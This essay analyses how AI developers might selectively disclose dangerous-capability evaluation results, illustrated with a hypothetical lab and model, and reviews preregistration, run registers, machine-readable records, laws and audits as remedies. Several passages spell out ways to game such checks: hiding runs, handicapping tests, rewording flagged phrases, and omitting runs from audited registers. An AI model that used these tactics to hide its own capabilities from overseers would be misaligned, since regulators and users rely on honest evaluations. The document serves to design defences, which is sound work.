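In these models, the evidence is fixed, but Example Lab decides how much testing to do. Suppose it can run a test that a safe AI model passes 90 percent of the time and a dangerous one 20 percent. Readers initially put the probability that Heron 2 is dangerous at 50 percent. If they know that Example Lab ran the test once and Heron 2 passed, that probability falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18 percent.

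Suppose readers believe that Example Lab ran the test ten times in private and would show only the passes. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. A single published pass then leaves the probability of danger at 47 percent, almost where it started. To get below 18 percent, Example Lab would have to publish four passes, which bring it down to 11 percent. If it is honest, it therefore needs at least four runs to reassure readers as much as one openly declared run could have. This gives honest developers a commercial reason to want a format that makes the number of runs credible. Economists have studied this kind of problem, for example in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* and Henry's *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results: The Cost of Proving Your Honesty* (2009).

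Making runs visible could also discourage testing. Suppose Example Lab may release Heron 2 unless someone publishes evidence of danger. If the company can keep a bad result private, it loses little by running the test, and its engineers may learn something. But if readers will know that it ran the test, a bad result could delay the release, so the company may prefer not to test. In the worked case, this would lower *p*. Revealing which tests a developer ran is therefore much more useful when the developer cannot decline to run them.

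Mandatory disclosure may also leave gaps if enforcement is uncertain. Franke and Simons (2023) adapted Dye's model to a rule that firms must disclose their value if it is below a set level, or risk a penalty. In the model, the lowest-value firms disclose because of the rule, the highest-value firms disclose voluntarily, and those in the middle stay silent. If regulators required developers to report results only when they crossed a danger threshold, readers might see the worst and best results but not those just short of the threshold, where a second opinion would be most useful.

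A researcher can also manipulate a study without leaving anything out of the report. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) discusses a model of randomised trials in which a researcher uses private information to choose the subjects, decide who gets the treatment, or choose which results to report. The evaluator knows this is possible and approves the treatment only if the finding is strong enough. Example Lab could do the equivalent of choosing the subjects by filling its test with topics on which Heron 2 performs badly. The record would then contain every question and answer, so software would find no missing results.

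### Whether readers distrust silence

Laboratory experiments suggest that many people don't think as carefully about what a silent developer might be hiding as disclosure theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which a sender with private information decides whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information.

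Even a few trusting readers can change what a developer hides. In the case where everyone knows that a result exists (*p* = 1), the threshold rises from 0 to *n*/(1 + *n*) if a fraction *n* of readers still treat silence as a sign of average safety and the developer cares about readers' average opinion. A third of all results stay hidden when half of the readers are trusting, and a fifth stay hidden when a quarter are. So a format that reveals that a test exists would be necessary but not sufficient, because somebody also has to draw readers' attention to the missing score.

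The finding about feedback is discouraging for AI evaluations. A participant in an experiment can learn after each round what the sender was hiding, but a reader of a model report usually never discovers the unpublished score, and so has little chance to become more sceptical through experience. A visible warning where a result is missing could partly make up for this, if software can detect what is missing.

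*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* tests a situation closer to a form with some fields filled in and others blank. In its experiment, senders had either one or two attributes they could disclose. They revealed more unfavourable information when there were two, because they expected receivers to be more suspicious of a blank, particularly one beside a disclosed attribute. Receivers did not become more suspicious. The result offers some support for structured records, because additional fields may lead developers to disclose more. But developers could start leaving more fields blank if they discover that readers ignore the blanks.

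*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a sender can do with a large pool of genuine evidence, which are to show less of it than possible and to select the most persuasive pieces. The experiment confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions and suggested that selection is a more important distortion than concealment. A report that looks full may therefore still be selective. Example Lab could choose which rows a results table contains and then fill all of them.

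The participants in these experiments played for modest stakes and lacked the expertise and time that a government evaluator might have. Real senders also differ from those in the models. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than voluntary-disclosure models can explain, possibly because they worry about lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. In AI, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, even though that finding brings restrictions on its own product. The experiments are good evidence that readers can fail to punish silence, but not that every developer will take advantage of this.

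### How structure could help a strategic developer

A developer could exploit a format without breaking its rules, most easily by leaving optional fields empty. If Example Lab publishes Heron 2's score of 41 percent without saying that the model had no tools, the record still passes validation. Prose allows the same omission, and software can at least count the blanks in a structured record. But a blank is ambiguous for the same reason as silence in Dye's model. The value may not exist, a converter may have lost it, or the developer may be hiding it.

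A better format would require a reason for every blank, with options such as "not run", "run but withheld" and "unknown". Example Lab would then have to either admit that it had withheld a result or make a false statement. A false statement is much easier to punish than an empty field, which contains no claim to disprove. A former employee or an auditor with access to the logs could show that "not run" was untrue.

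Independence is harder to establish because contributors declare it themselves. Northgate could truthfully enter `third_party` even if Example Lab had paid for the work, supplied the model and kept the right to approve the report. The label would make the result look more independent than a paragraph describing the arrangement. Replacing the label with separate fields for who paid, who chose the tests and who could block publication would solve much of this problem. Readers would still need a way to check the answers, such as a statement signed by both parties, who would be liable if it were false.

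Developers could come to treat completeness scores as targets. Reuel and colleagues describe their score as a measure of "adequacy not rigor" and do not rank reports by it, but others easily could. A benchmark that lacked only the link to a preregistration, one of 28 fields, would score about 96 percent, even though that link is one of the few fields that could help a reader discover an unreported result. A purchaser who required at least 90 percent would reward developers for completing the easy fields. Weighting the fields differently would help only until developers learned the weights. It would be safer to require the few fields that help reveal unreported results and leave the score to the collection's maintainers, who can use it to find gaps in their data.

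Linked claims make it easier to quote one favourable statement without its context. Example Lab's marketing staff could cite the statement that Heron 2 has less knowledge of a laboratory procedure than a specialist, and omit the challenge to the elicitation behind it. The links also make such selective quotation easier to detect, but only for readers who follow them. Evaluation Cards has a summary mode for policymakers, who told the designers that they had little time for technical detail. This mode can reduce the configuration of a metric to one sentence, such as "Higher scores rank higher". Such summaries are useful, but a summary of a dangerous-capability claim should always show unresolved challenges, even if it leaves out almost everything else.

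Developers could also avoid unwelcome comparisons by inventing fields or metrics. Suppose Example Lab reports "risk-adjusted troubleshooting accuracy" instead of ordinary accuracy. The record would be valid, but no program could compare the score with other developers' scores. New tests sometimes need new metrics, so a schema that banned them would soon be out of date. A reasonable compromise is to accept a custom metric only if the developer also reports the nearest standard metric or the item-level data others need to calculate it.

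The most general worry is that people will trust a record because it looks technical. An official in a hurry might take a green tick for schema validation to mean that someone has checked the result. The experiments on silence make this plausible, since people who overlook missing information are unlikely to ask what a tick doesn't cover. A simple remedy is a clearer label, such as "Format valid; result not independently reproduced", which would be hard to misread. How much unearned trust structured records attract is still an empirical question, and economists have not tested these ideas on readers of evaluation records.

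### Evidence from company accounts

The closest large-scale precedent is financial reporting. Since 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to tag the figures in their accounts using XBRL, a language in which each number carries a machine-readable label such as "Revenues". Companies choose labels from a standard list but may create their own, called extensions, when none fits. At first they tagged each footnote as a single block of text, and a year later they also had to tag the individual numbers in it. The largest companies started first and smaller ones followed over the next two years, which lets researchers compare companies that had started tagging with others that had not.

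Managers can use the discretion that accounting rules allow to make profits look better or smoother, a practice called earnings management. Researchers usually estimate it from discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that neither cash flows nor normal business conditions explain. In *Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?*, Kim, Kim and Lim (2019) compared these accruals before and after companies adopted XBRL, a machine-readable reporting format. They found that the absolute size of the accruals fell significantly, and they connected the fall with the use of standard rather than custom labels. This is the best evidence that machine-readable reporting can restrain strategic behaviour.

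The timing of adoption weakens the finding, because companies began adopting just after the financial crisis, when accruals were changing for other reasons. The order of adoption also depended on company size, so the early and late groups already differed. Discretionary accruals are an estimate, and a fall in them could mean that managers had switched to methods the estimate misses.

*The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) uses the staggered start of detailed footnote tagging to compare companies that had to begin with similar ones that did not. Companies increased the amount of quantitative information in their footnotes when detailed tagging began, even though each additional number now meant more work and was easier for critics to find. The result fits the laboratory finding that senders disclose more when they expect closer scrutiny,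 and it counts against the fear that structured reporting would lead developers to publish as little as possible.

Custom labels have been more of a problem. In *Flex or Break?*, Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2011) found that 40 percent of the custom labels they examined in early XBRL filings were unnecessary because the standard list already contained an equivalent. Many of these were probably mistakes by people using an unfamiliar system, not attempts to prevent comparison, but the effect on a reader's software is the same. There is less agreement about terms in AI evaluation than in accounting, so the share of avoidable custom fields could easily be higher unless someone reviews them.

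Companies also adapt their language to machines. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used the SEC's download logs to estimate how many of a company's readers were automated. Machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies that expected more machine downloads produced filings that software could process more easily. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation increase in machine readability.

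They then looked at tone. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and investors' software began using it to score company reports. After that, companies with many machine readers used fewer words on the list, relative to words that only an older, general-purpose dictionary classed as negative. A general improvement in business conditions does not easily explain the change, because good news should have reduced both kinds of negative word. Companies seem to have learned which words the software counted and used fewer of them.

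Developers could do the same with model reports. If a regulator's program searches rule-out claims for phrases such as "could not exclude", a developer can express the same doubt in words the program doesn't recognise. A field with fixed options leaves less room for this, but the developer still decides which option applies. Regulators could keep their exact search rules private and have people read a random sample of reports, although secret rules would make it harder for honest developers to know what to disclose.

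Easy access to official records may have another drawback. *More is Less* examines the 1990s introduction of EDGAR, the SEC's online archive, which made company filings immediately and freely available; it does not study XBRL. It hypothesizes that outsiders who can easily get a company's own information will spend less on gathering other information, so managers will learn less from the share price. The evidence is consistent with this, and the main result comes from shares that trade easily, where investors can best profit from private research. In AI, the equivalent would be a journalist or an official who reads a well-organised database of developers' results and stops looking for outside tests. But outside testers earn nothing from trading on their findings, and a database that shows which results nobody has reproduced could just as well guide them to useful work.

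The analogy with company accounts is favourable to structured formats because companies must file on fixed dates, under common accounting rules, with auditors to check the figures and courts to punish false ones. XBRL added machine-readable labels to a system that already worked reasonably well, and part of the improvement after 2009 may have depended on that system. A voluntary record of AI evaluations has far fewer of these safeguards.

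The companies in these studies also could not pretend to have no results. Smith asks how a firm could lack any worthwhile information about its earnings, and investors know that every listed company has a revenue figure, so *p* in the worked case would already be close to 1. When Example Lab says nothing about how Heron 2 performs after fine-tuning, readers don't know whether a result exists, a problem that did not arise with XBRL.

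## Registering tests in advance and requiring complete reports

Nobody outside Example Lab can tell whether the company tested a fine-tuned Heron 2, because evaluation records exist only for runs that somebody chose to publish. Preregistration and a register of runs could supply the missing information. A preregistration is a time-stamped statement of the test, scoring rule and threshold, which the tester makes before the run and either publishes or seals. A register of runs lists every evaluation a developer has started, including those with unpublished results.

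Preregistration prevents a developer from making some choices after seeing the score. If Example Lab registers 45 percent as the danger line and Heron 2 scores 47, the company can't move the line to 50 without readers noticing. But it could still publish a misleadingly low score by registering a test with no tools and one-token answers and following that plan exactly. A register of runs shows the attempts behind a published score, but it doesn't stop the developer from deciding afterwards what counts as dangerous.

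| What the developer could select | Effect of a preregistration | Effect of a register of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | fixes the list, if the plan names every test | shows tests without a published result |
| Model variants | fixes which variant counts | shows the other variants |
| Runs | fixes how many count and how to combine them | shows every repeat |
| Settings | fixes them, even if they are weak | shows the other settings |
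| Scoring rules and thresholds | fixes them | none |
| Tests to avoid altogether | none | shows that nobody ran them |

Part of a register for Heron 2 might look like this:

```text
Run  Started       Variant       Test and settings          Result
114  4 May, 09:10  helpful-only  laboratory test, no tools  41%
115  4 May, 13:40  helpful-only  laboratory test, tools     withheld
116  5 May, 08:20  helpful-only  laboratory test, tools     stopped early
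```

Readers can see from the register that a run with tools took place and that Example Lab is withholding the result, though they can't see that Heron 2 scored 66 percent in run 115. They can therefore treat the company's silence as bad news without having to guess whether a result exists. They can also see that there was no run with fine-tuning, so the company is silent about fine-tuning because it didn't do the test, which is a different fault from hiding an alarming score.

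Example Lab could keep this list itself and leave out run 115. To prevent that, each run has to be listed before it produces a score, and someone other than the developer should keep the list. The testing software could send an outside institute a serial number and a hash of the plan, and start the run only after receiving a receipt. An employee could still run the test with other software, but an auditor could look for such runs in the company's computing logs. Developers test their models constantly during training, so a register of every test would be too long for anyone to read. A more practical register would cover only dangerous-capability tests, but include every model variant and every abandoned attempt.

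### The steps of PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, set out a procedure for planning, preregistering and reporting an AI evaluation. It has six phases:

1. Goals and objectives. The evaluators state why they are doing the evaluation, what they are testing and what would count as success. They also list their resources and the problems they foresee.
2. Evaluation design. They survey the available methods, choose one, justify the choice and specify how they will analyse the data.
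3. Project plan. They draft a timetable, circulate the plan for comments and submit everything so far to a time-stamped repository. This is the preregistration.
4. Data collection. They run pilots, adjust the protocol if necessary, document the changes and then collect the full data.
5. Data analysis. They look for unexpected patterns, carry out the planned analysis, test its assumptions and inspect unusual results.
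6. Conclusions and review. They draw conclusions, review the process, decide what to do next and complete the registration with a final report that explains every deviation from the plan.

Suppose Northgate registers a test of Heron 2 with a limit of 500 tokens per answer, and the pilot shows that the limit cuts off half of the answers. If Northgate raises the limit to 2,000 and reports the change, readers can judge whether the change was reasonable, which they couldn't do if Northgate reported only the final limit.

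Because the pilots come after the registration, evaluators may see some scores before they settle on the final method. This lets honest testers change a plan that doesn't work, but it also lets a strategic developer call an unwelcome first result a pilot. Listing every pilot in a register of runs would make that much harder.

The accompanying paper, *PREP-Eval*, explains why the procedure is needed. Carro and colleagues found very little in recent model reports from some of the largest developers about why the company had chosen its benchmarks, beyond their popularity, or whether it had run others. They applied the protocol to six cases, including a choice between two face-recognition systems and a search for prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods. None of these cases tests a current frontier model for dangerous capabilities. The protocol also can't force a team that dislikes its result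 to complete the sixth phase, although a public registration with no final report would look suspicious.

### Preregistered evaluations in practice

Some researchers already preregister AI evaluations. One example is *norregel* (2026), a benchmark about dated numbers in Norwegian law. Its author published the plan on Zenodo, a public archive, at 16:18 on 16 October 2026, and the first log with a test question began about 13 minutes later. Preparing the plan had already improved the test. The author had audited an earlier version with language-model agents and found a question with a wrong answer key and answer formats that the scoring program couldn't read.

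The plan also required the author to publish the list of models before any result. The author fixed the list on a local computer seconds before the first log began, but published it only after finishing the runs and the analysis, and reported this as a deviation. The public time stamp therefore covers the plan but not the choice of models, so readers have to trust that the author didn't drop a model.

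*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes in a model's persona during long coding sessions, includes 15 preregistration documents and a file of their hashes. The originals all pass the hash check, but six of the copies for reviewers fail because the researchers had removed their own names. Thirteen of the documents give a date in April 2026 when the researchers say they locked them, but hashes released with the results can't confirm those dates. Confirming a date requires giving the hash to an outside party before the run.

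Reuel and colleagues found the preregistration field empty for all 635 benchmarks in Evaluation Cards, so readers of the site could not go from any benchmark to a plan and compare the two. This doesn't mean that nobody preregisters evaluations, because the field is specific to Evaluation Cards and apparently none of the site's sources fills it automatically.

### A commitment that software can check

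PRML is a small project that lets software check whether a tester has kept to a registered threshold. Its developer describes it in a funding appeal on the website Manifund. Before a run, the tester enters the plan in a text file with nine fields. Software computes the file's hash, and an independent authority signs the hash and the time. The tester can also put the hash in a public log called Rekor. After the run, anyone can check the commitment offline with a program that returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED.

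The file needs a strictly defined layout because the hashes would differ if one program wrote a threshold as 0.45 and another wrote it as 0.450. The developer has written versions in four programming languages and reports that they produce identical files.

Suppose Example Lab locks the rule "Heron 2 scores below 45 percent". If the model then scores 41 percent, the program returns PASS. If someone later changes 45 to 50 in the file, the hash no longer matches and the program returns TAMPERED. PRML's developer claims only that it proves the threshold was set before the score was known. It doesn't prove that the score is correct, which takes attestation, or that 45 percent is a sensible threshold.

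The time stamp shows that the file existed by nine o'clock on 4 May, but not that the run started later. Example Lab could test Heron 2 on 3 May, see a score of 41 percent, lock a threshold of 45 the next morning and then report a run on 5 May. PRML doesn't yet have a standard way to tie a commitment to evidence from the run. The developer calls this the main remaining technical gap and is seeking $13,000 to close it. Example Lab could also lock three files, with thresholds of 35, 45 and 55 percent, and later show only the most convenient one. A public registry would expose this only if it listed every commitment under the name of whoever made it.

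Hardly anyone uses PRML yet. The developer had paid for the work since April 2026 and, by the end of August, had no outside funding or paying customers. The UK AI Security Institute lists a PRML adapter for Inspect in a catalogue of extensions. The developer plans to stop active development unless PRML gains a serious user by 1 February 2027. A serious user could be an organisation that refuses to accept evaluations without a PRML receipt, a paying customer, or a testing framework that includes PRML as an option. The appeal originally gave an earlier deadline and a narrower condition, and the developer disclosed both changes in a correction.

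The developer also studied how often testers disclose their thresholds. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme for testing AI applications, asks participants to publish theirs. A reader could work out the rule for passing in only 3 of its 29 published case studies, and only one stated a number. The developer has an interest in finding that thresholds are missing, but has published its assessment of each document so that others can check it.

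One assurance firm objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. If clients trust the firm, a cryptographic receipt adds little. A receipt is more useful when a developer tests its own model, because outsiders have less reason to believe the developer's claim that it set the criteria before testing.

### What registers did in medicine

Medicine has required registration for long enough to show what it can achieve. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, opened in 2000. A 2007 law, the FDA Amendments Act, made the sponsors of many trials register them and post summary results there. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that the law didn't cover with later ones that it did:

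| | Before the law | Under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 65 of 101 (64%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Results posted on the register | 10 of 101 (10%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Positive result | 72 of 101 (71%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Other results: never published | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Other results: published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The share of positive trials rose, although registration is supposed to expose failures. Chance could explain the rise because the later group is small, and the study includes only trials behind drugs that regulators approved. The reporting of disappointing trials is more informative. Before the law, journals published 91 of the trials in the study, and 79 of them (87 percent) would have seemed positive to a reader who took the misleading papers at face value. The true share was 71 percent. Under the law, 88 percent would have seemed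 positive, compared with a true share of 85 percent. Other changes over the same years may have helped narrow the gap, but a register of AI evaluations should aim for the same result.

Reporting is much worse where the law doesn't apply or nobody enforces it. ClinicalTrials.gov contained more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but the law's requirements don't cover most of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests of a drug in people, are among those exempt. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Five years later, 19 percent had no results anywhere, including in conference abstracts. Researchers had posted summary results on the register for 46 percent, compared with 77 percent of trials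 under American mandates. The gap suggests that a legal duty helps even when officials rarely impose fines, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

British universities did worse. In October 2020, thirty of them had 1,468 overdue trials without summary results on the American register, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. When results appeared, they came an average of 981 days after the trial ended. The study's tracking tool classified only four of the overdue trials as covered by the American law, so nearly all the omissions were legal.

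*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers left finished trials marked as "ongoing" in the register indefinitely to avoid disclosing the results. An AI developer could do the same with a run, so a register of runs needs a deadline after which any run still marked "ongoing" counts as withheld.

Even a published trial can depart from its plan. Researchers may register one measure of success, such as survival after a year, and then report another that looks better, which is called outcome switching. The COMPare project at the University of Oxford checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their plans. On average, the papers correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and added about five undeclared outcomes each. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the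 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

COMPare's staff had to compare papers with plans by hand, and ordinary readers often can't find the plan. In the California study, only 45 percent of the papers gave the trial's registration number. If every AI evaluation record had to link to its registration, and both used the same fields, software could flag a changed metric, a missing test or a new threshold. A person would still have to decide whether the change was justified, and a journal or regulator would have to act on it.

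### Testing first and registering afterwards

Drug trials involve many people over months or years, so it is hard to run one in secret and register it afterwards. This would be easier with a benchmark run, which may take minutes. Horton and colleagues, who use language models to simulate people in economic experiments, argue that when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it.

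In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that cheap runs make preregistration more necessary, because a researcher can easily try many versions of an experiment and report only one. Vaccaro illustrates this with anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a person's estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have found a respectable-looking experiment supporting almost any conclusion. Publishing the code wouldn't reveal this selection, because other people could repeat the reported experiment without learning about the rest.

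A more serious objection is that a developer could experiment until it finds a favourable setup and then register only that. Vaccaro's template therefore requires researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced the plan. They must also confirm that they have not started collecting the data, and Vaccaro encourages them to archive the complete logs. If they expect to change the method after a pilot, they register the rule for changing it. Northgate, for example, could commit to doubling the token limit if the limit cuts off more than a tenth of the answers in the pilot. Vaccaro accepts that researchers can still lie, but expects the written record to make lying riskier.

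Hiding runs made before registration would be riskier if a third party kept the logs. When Northgate tests Example Lab's model Heron 2 over the internet, Example Lab's servers receive every question, so Example Lab could confirm how many runs came before the registration. But when Example Lab tests its own model, it controls both the test and the logs. A register of runs therefore matters most for first-party evaluations, and the developer shouldn't be the only one to hold it.

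*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a different safeguard, in which researchers register an experiment and then run it on the first suitable model that any company releases afterwards, so they can't tune the method on that model beforehand. They must define "suitable" precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a new model qualifies. The proposal is for studies in which a language model labels data, not for tests of the model's own abilities.

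They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by people. In the second, models judged which of two days in a person's food diary had fewer calories; the later day should have fewer about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful manipulation if it moved the result at least three percentage points in the desired direction.

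On the next model, 17 of 23 manipulations failed for the peer reviews and 32 of 44 failed for the food diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering their study six days before xAI released Grok 4.20. Six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

Luck explains part of this. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs of diary days would reach the 53 percent threshold about 31 percent of the time, so some successes might not have recurred even on the same model. In the paper, 24 percent of all valid diary results reached the threshold. Among combinations that had succeeded on one model, 27 percent succeeded on the next, so choosing a combination for its earlier success brought almost no advantage. For the peer reviews, the corresponding figures were 12 and 26 percent, so some of the tuning did carry over. The protocol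 seems to remove much, but not all, of the benefit of manipulation. It also adds little delay, since a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited about two weeks on average for a new model.

Example Lab could adapt the idea by registering its test of Heron 3 before training ends. The protection would be weaker, because the company has the model first and can test early versions in private. Handicaps also carry over from one model to the next more reliably than lucky prompts do. For example, a ban on tools would probably lower the scores of both Heron 2 and Heron 3. A method fixed in advance might also suit the new model badly, while a real attacker would adapt their method to the model.

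For a claim that a model lacks a capability, the plan should set a minimum level of elicitation, allow the testers to do more, and commit the developer to reporting the highest score from any run. Extra attempts could only weaken the claim, so the developer would gain nothing by repeating the test until the score was low. But the developer would have a reason to stop at the minimum, so someone else should set it.

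### What the law requires developers to report

Existing rules make developers report some of their tests but don't require a public register of runs. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, comes closest. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits them to send the EU's AI Office a report with all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks. They also describe how they elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

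Signatories must report all relevant results, so they can't leave one out just because it is unfavourable. But they initially decide which results are relevant, and the public may see only a summary. The random samples are a useful check because officials could notice blank answers or refusals that wouldn't show up in a total score.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, relies more on public disclosure. When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its own safety framework, gives their results and states how much outside evaluators were involved. The report must therefore include bad results from these assessments, but it can omit exploratory tests outside the framework and summarise ten runs in one sentence. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements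 about catastrophic risk, which could cover a false "not run" in a structured record.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Companies that only build applications on other developers' models are exempt.

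Under the amendment, the Act's extra duties for large developers apply above $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. For a company that earns billions, $1 million may be less than the cost of delaying a release, so damage to its reputation could matter more than the fine.

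Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires developers to publish evaluation results in a machine-readable form, so a PDF is enough. New York may be able to introduce such a requirement more easily. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules to implement the Act. If the office's powers extend to the form of the transparency report, it could ask for evaluation records and links to preregistrations without new legislation.

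### Standards and audits

Voluntary standards could fill in details that the laws omit. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. PRML's developer reports that the draft compares documenting the criteria in advance with scientific preregistration. The guidance is not binding, but a company or government agency could require it in a contract.

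Another standard, AEF-1, covers evaluations by outsiders. It sets "minimum operating conditions", one of which is enough technical access to assess the features under test, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain. The EU Code similarly calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

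| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | asking questions and reading the answers | minimal |
| AL2 | some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible words | substantial |
| AL3 | full access to the model's internals, including fine-tuning | comprehensive |

Access and time both affect whether outsiders can detect selective reporting. A tester at AL1 can show that Heron 2 does better with tools than Example Lab's published score suggests, but cannot learn about run 115. A tester who also receives the company's internal results can ask why that run is missing from the model report. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which leaves little time to study someone else's tests as well as run new ones.

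Unlike an evaluator, an auditor checks the company's conduct as well as its model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. They recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

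Certifying that a register of runs is complete means ruling out deception, which limits what anyone can promise about the register. An auditor with access to computing logs could still make it risky for a company to omit runs. Suppose Example Lab started 200 dangerous-capability runs and left five out of the register. If the auditor picks 60 of the 200 from the logs at random and looks for each in the register, the chance of finding at least one omission is about 84 percent. If the lab left out only one run, the chance falls to 30 percent, and a single run can be enough to refute a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The auditor should therefore check every run of the most important tests and sample the rest.

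The auditor also needs to be independent. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Software could help if auditors published their findings as linked claims. When Example Lab changed Heron 2's weights or registered a new test of it, the software would flag for another review every finding that depended on the old version.
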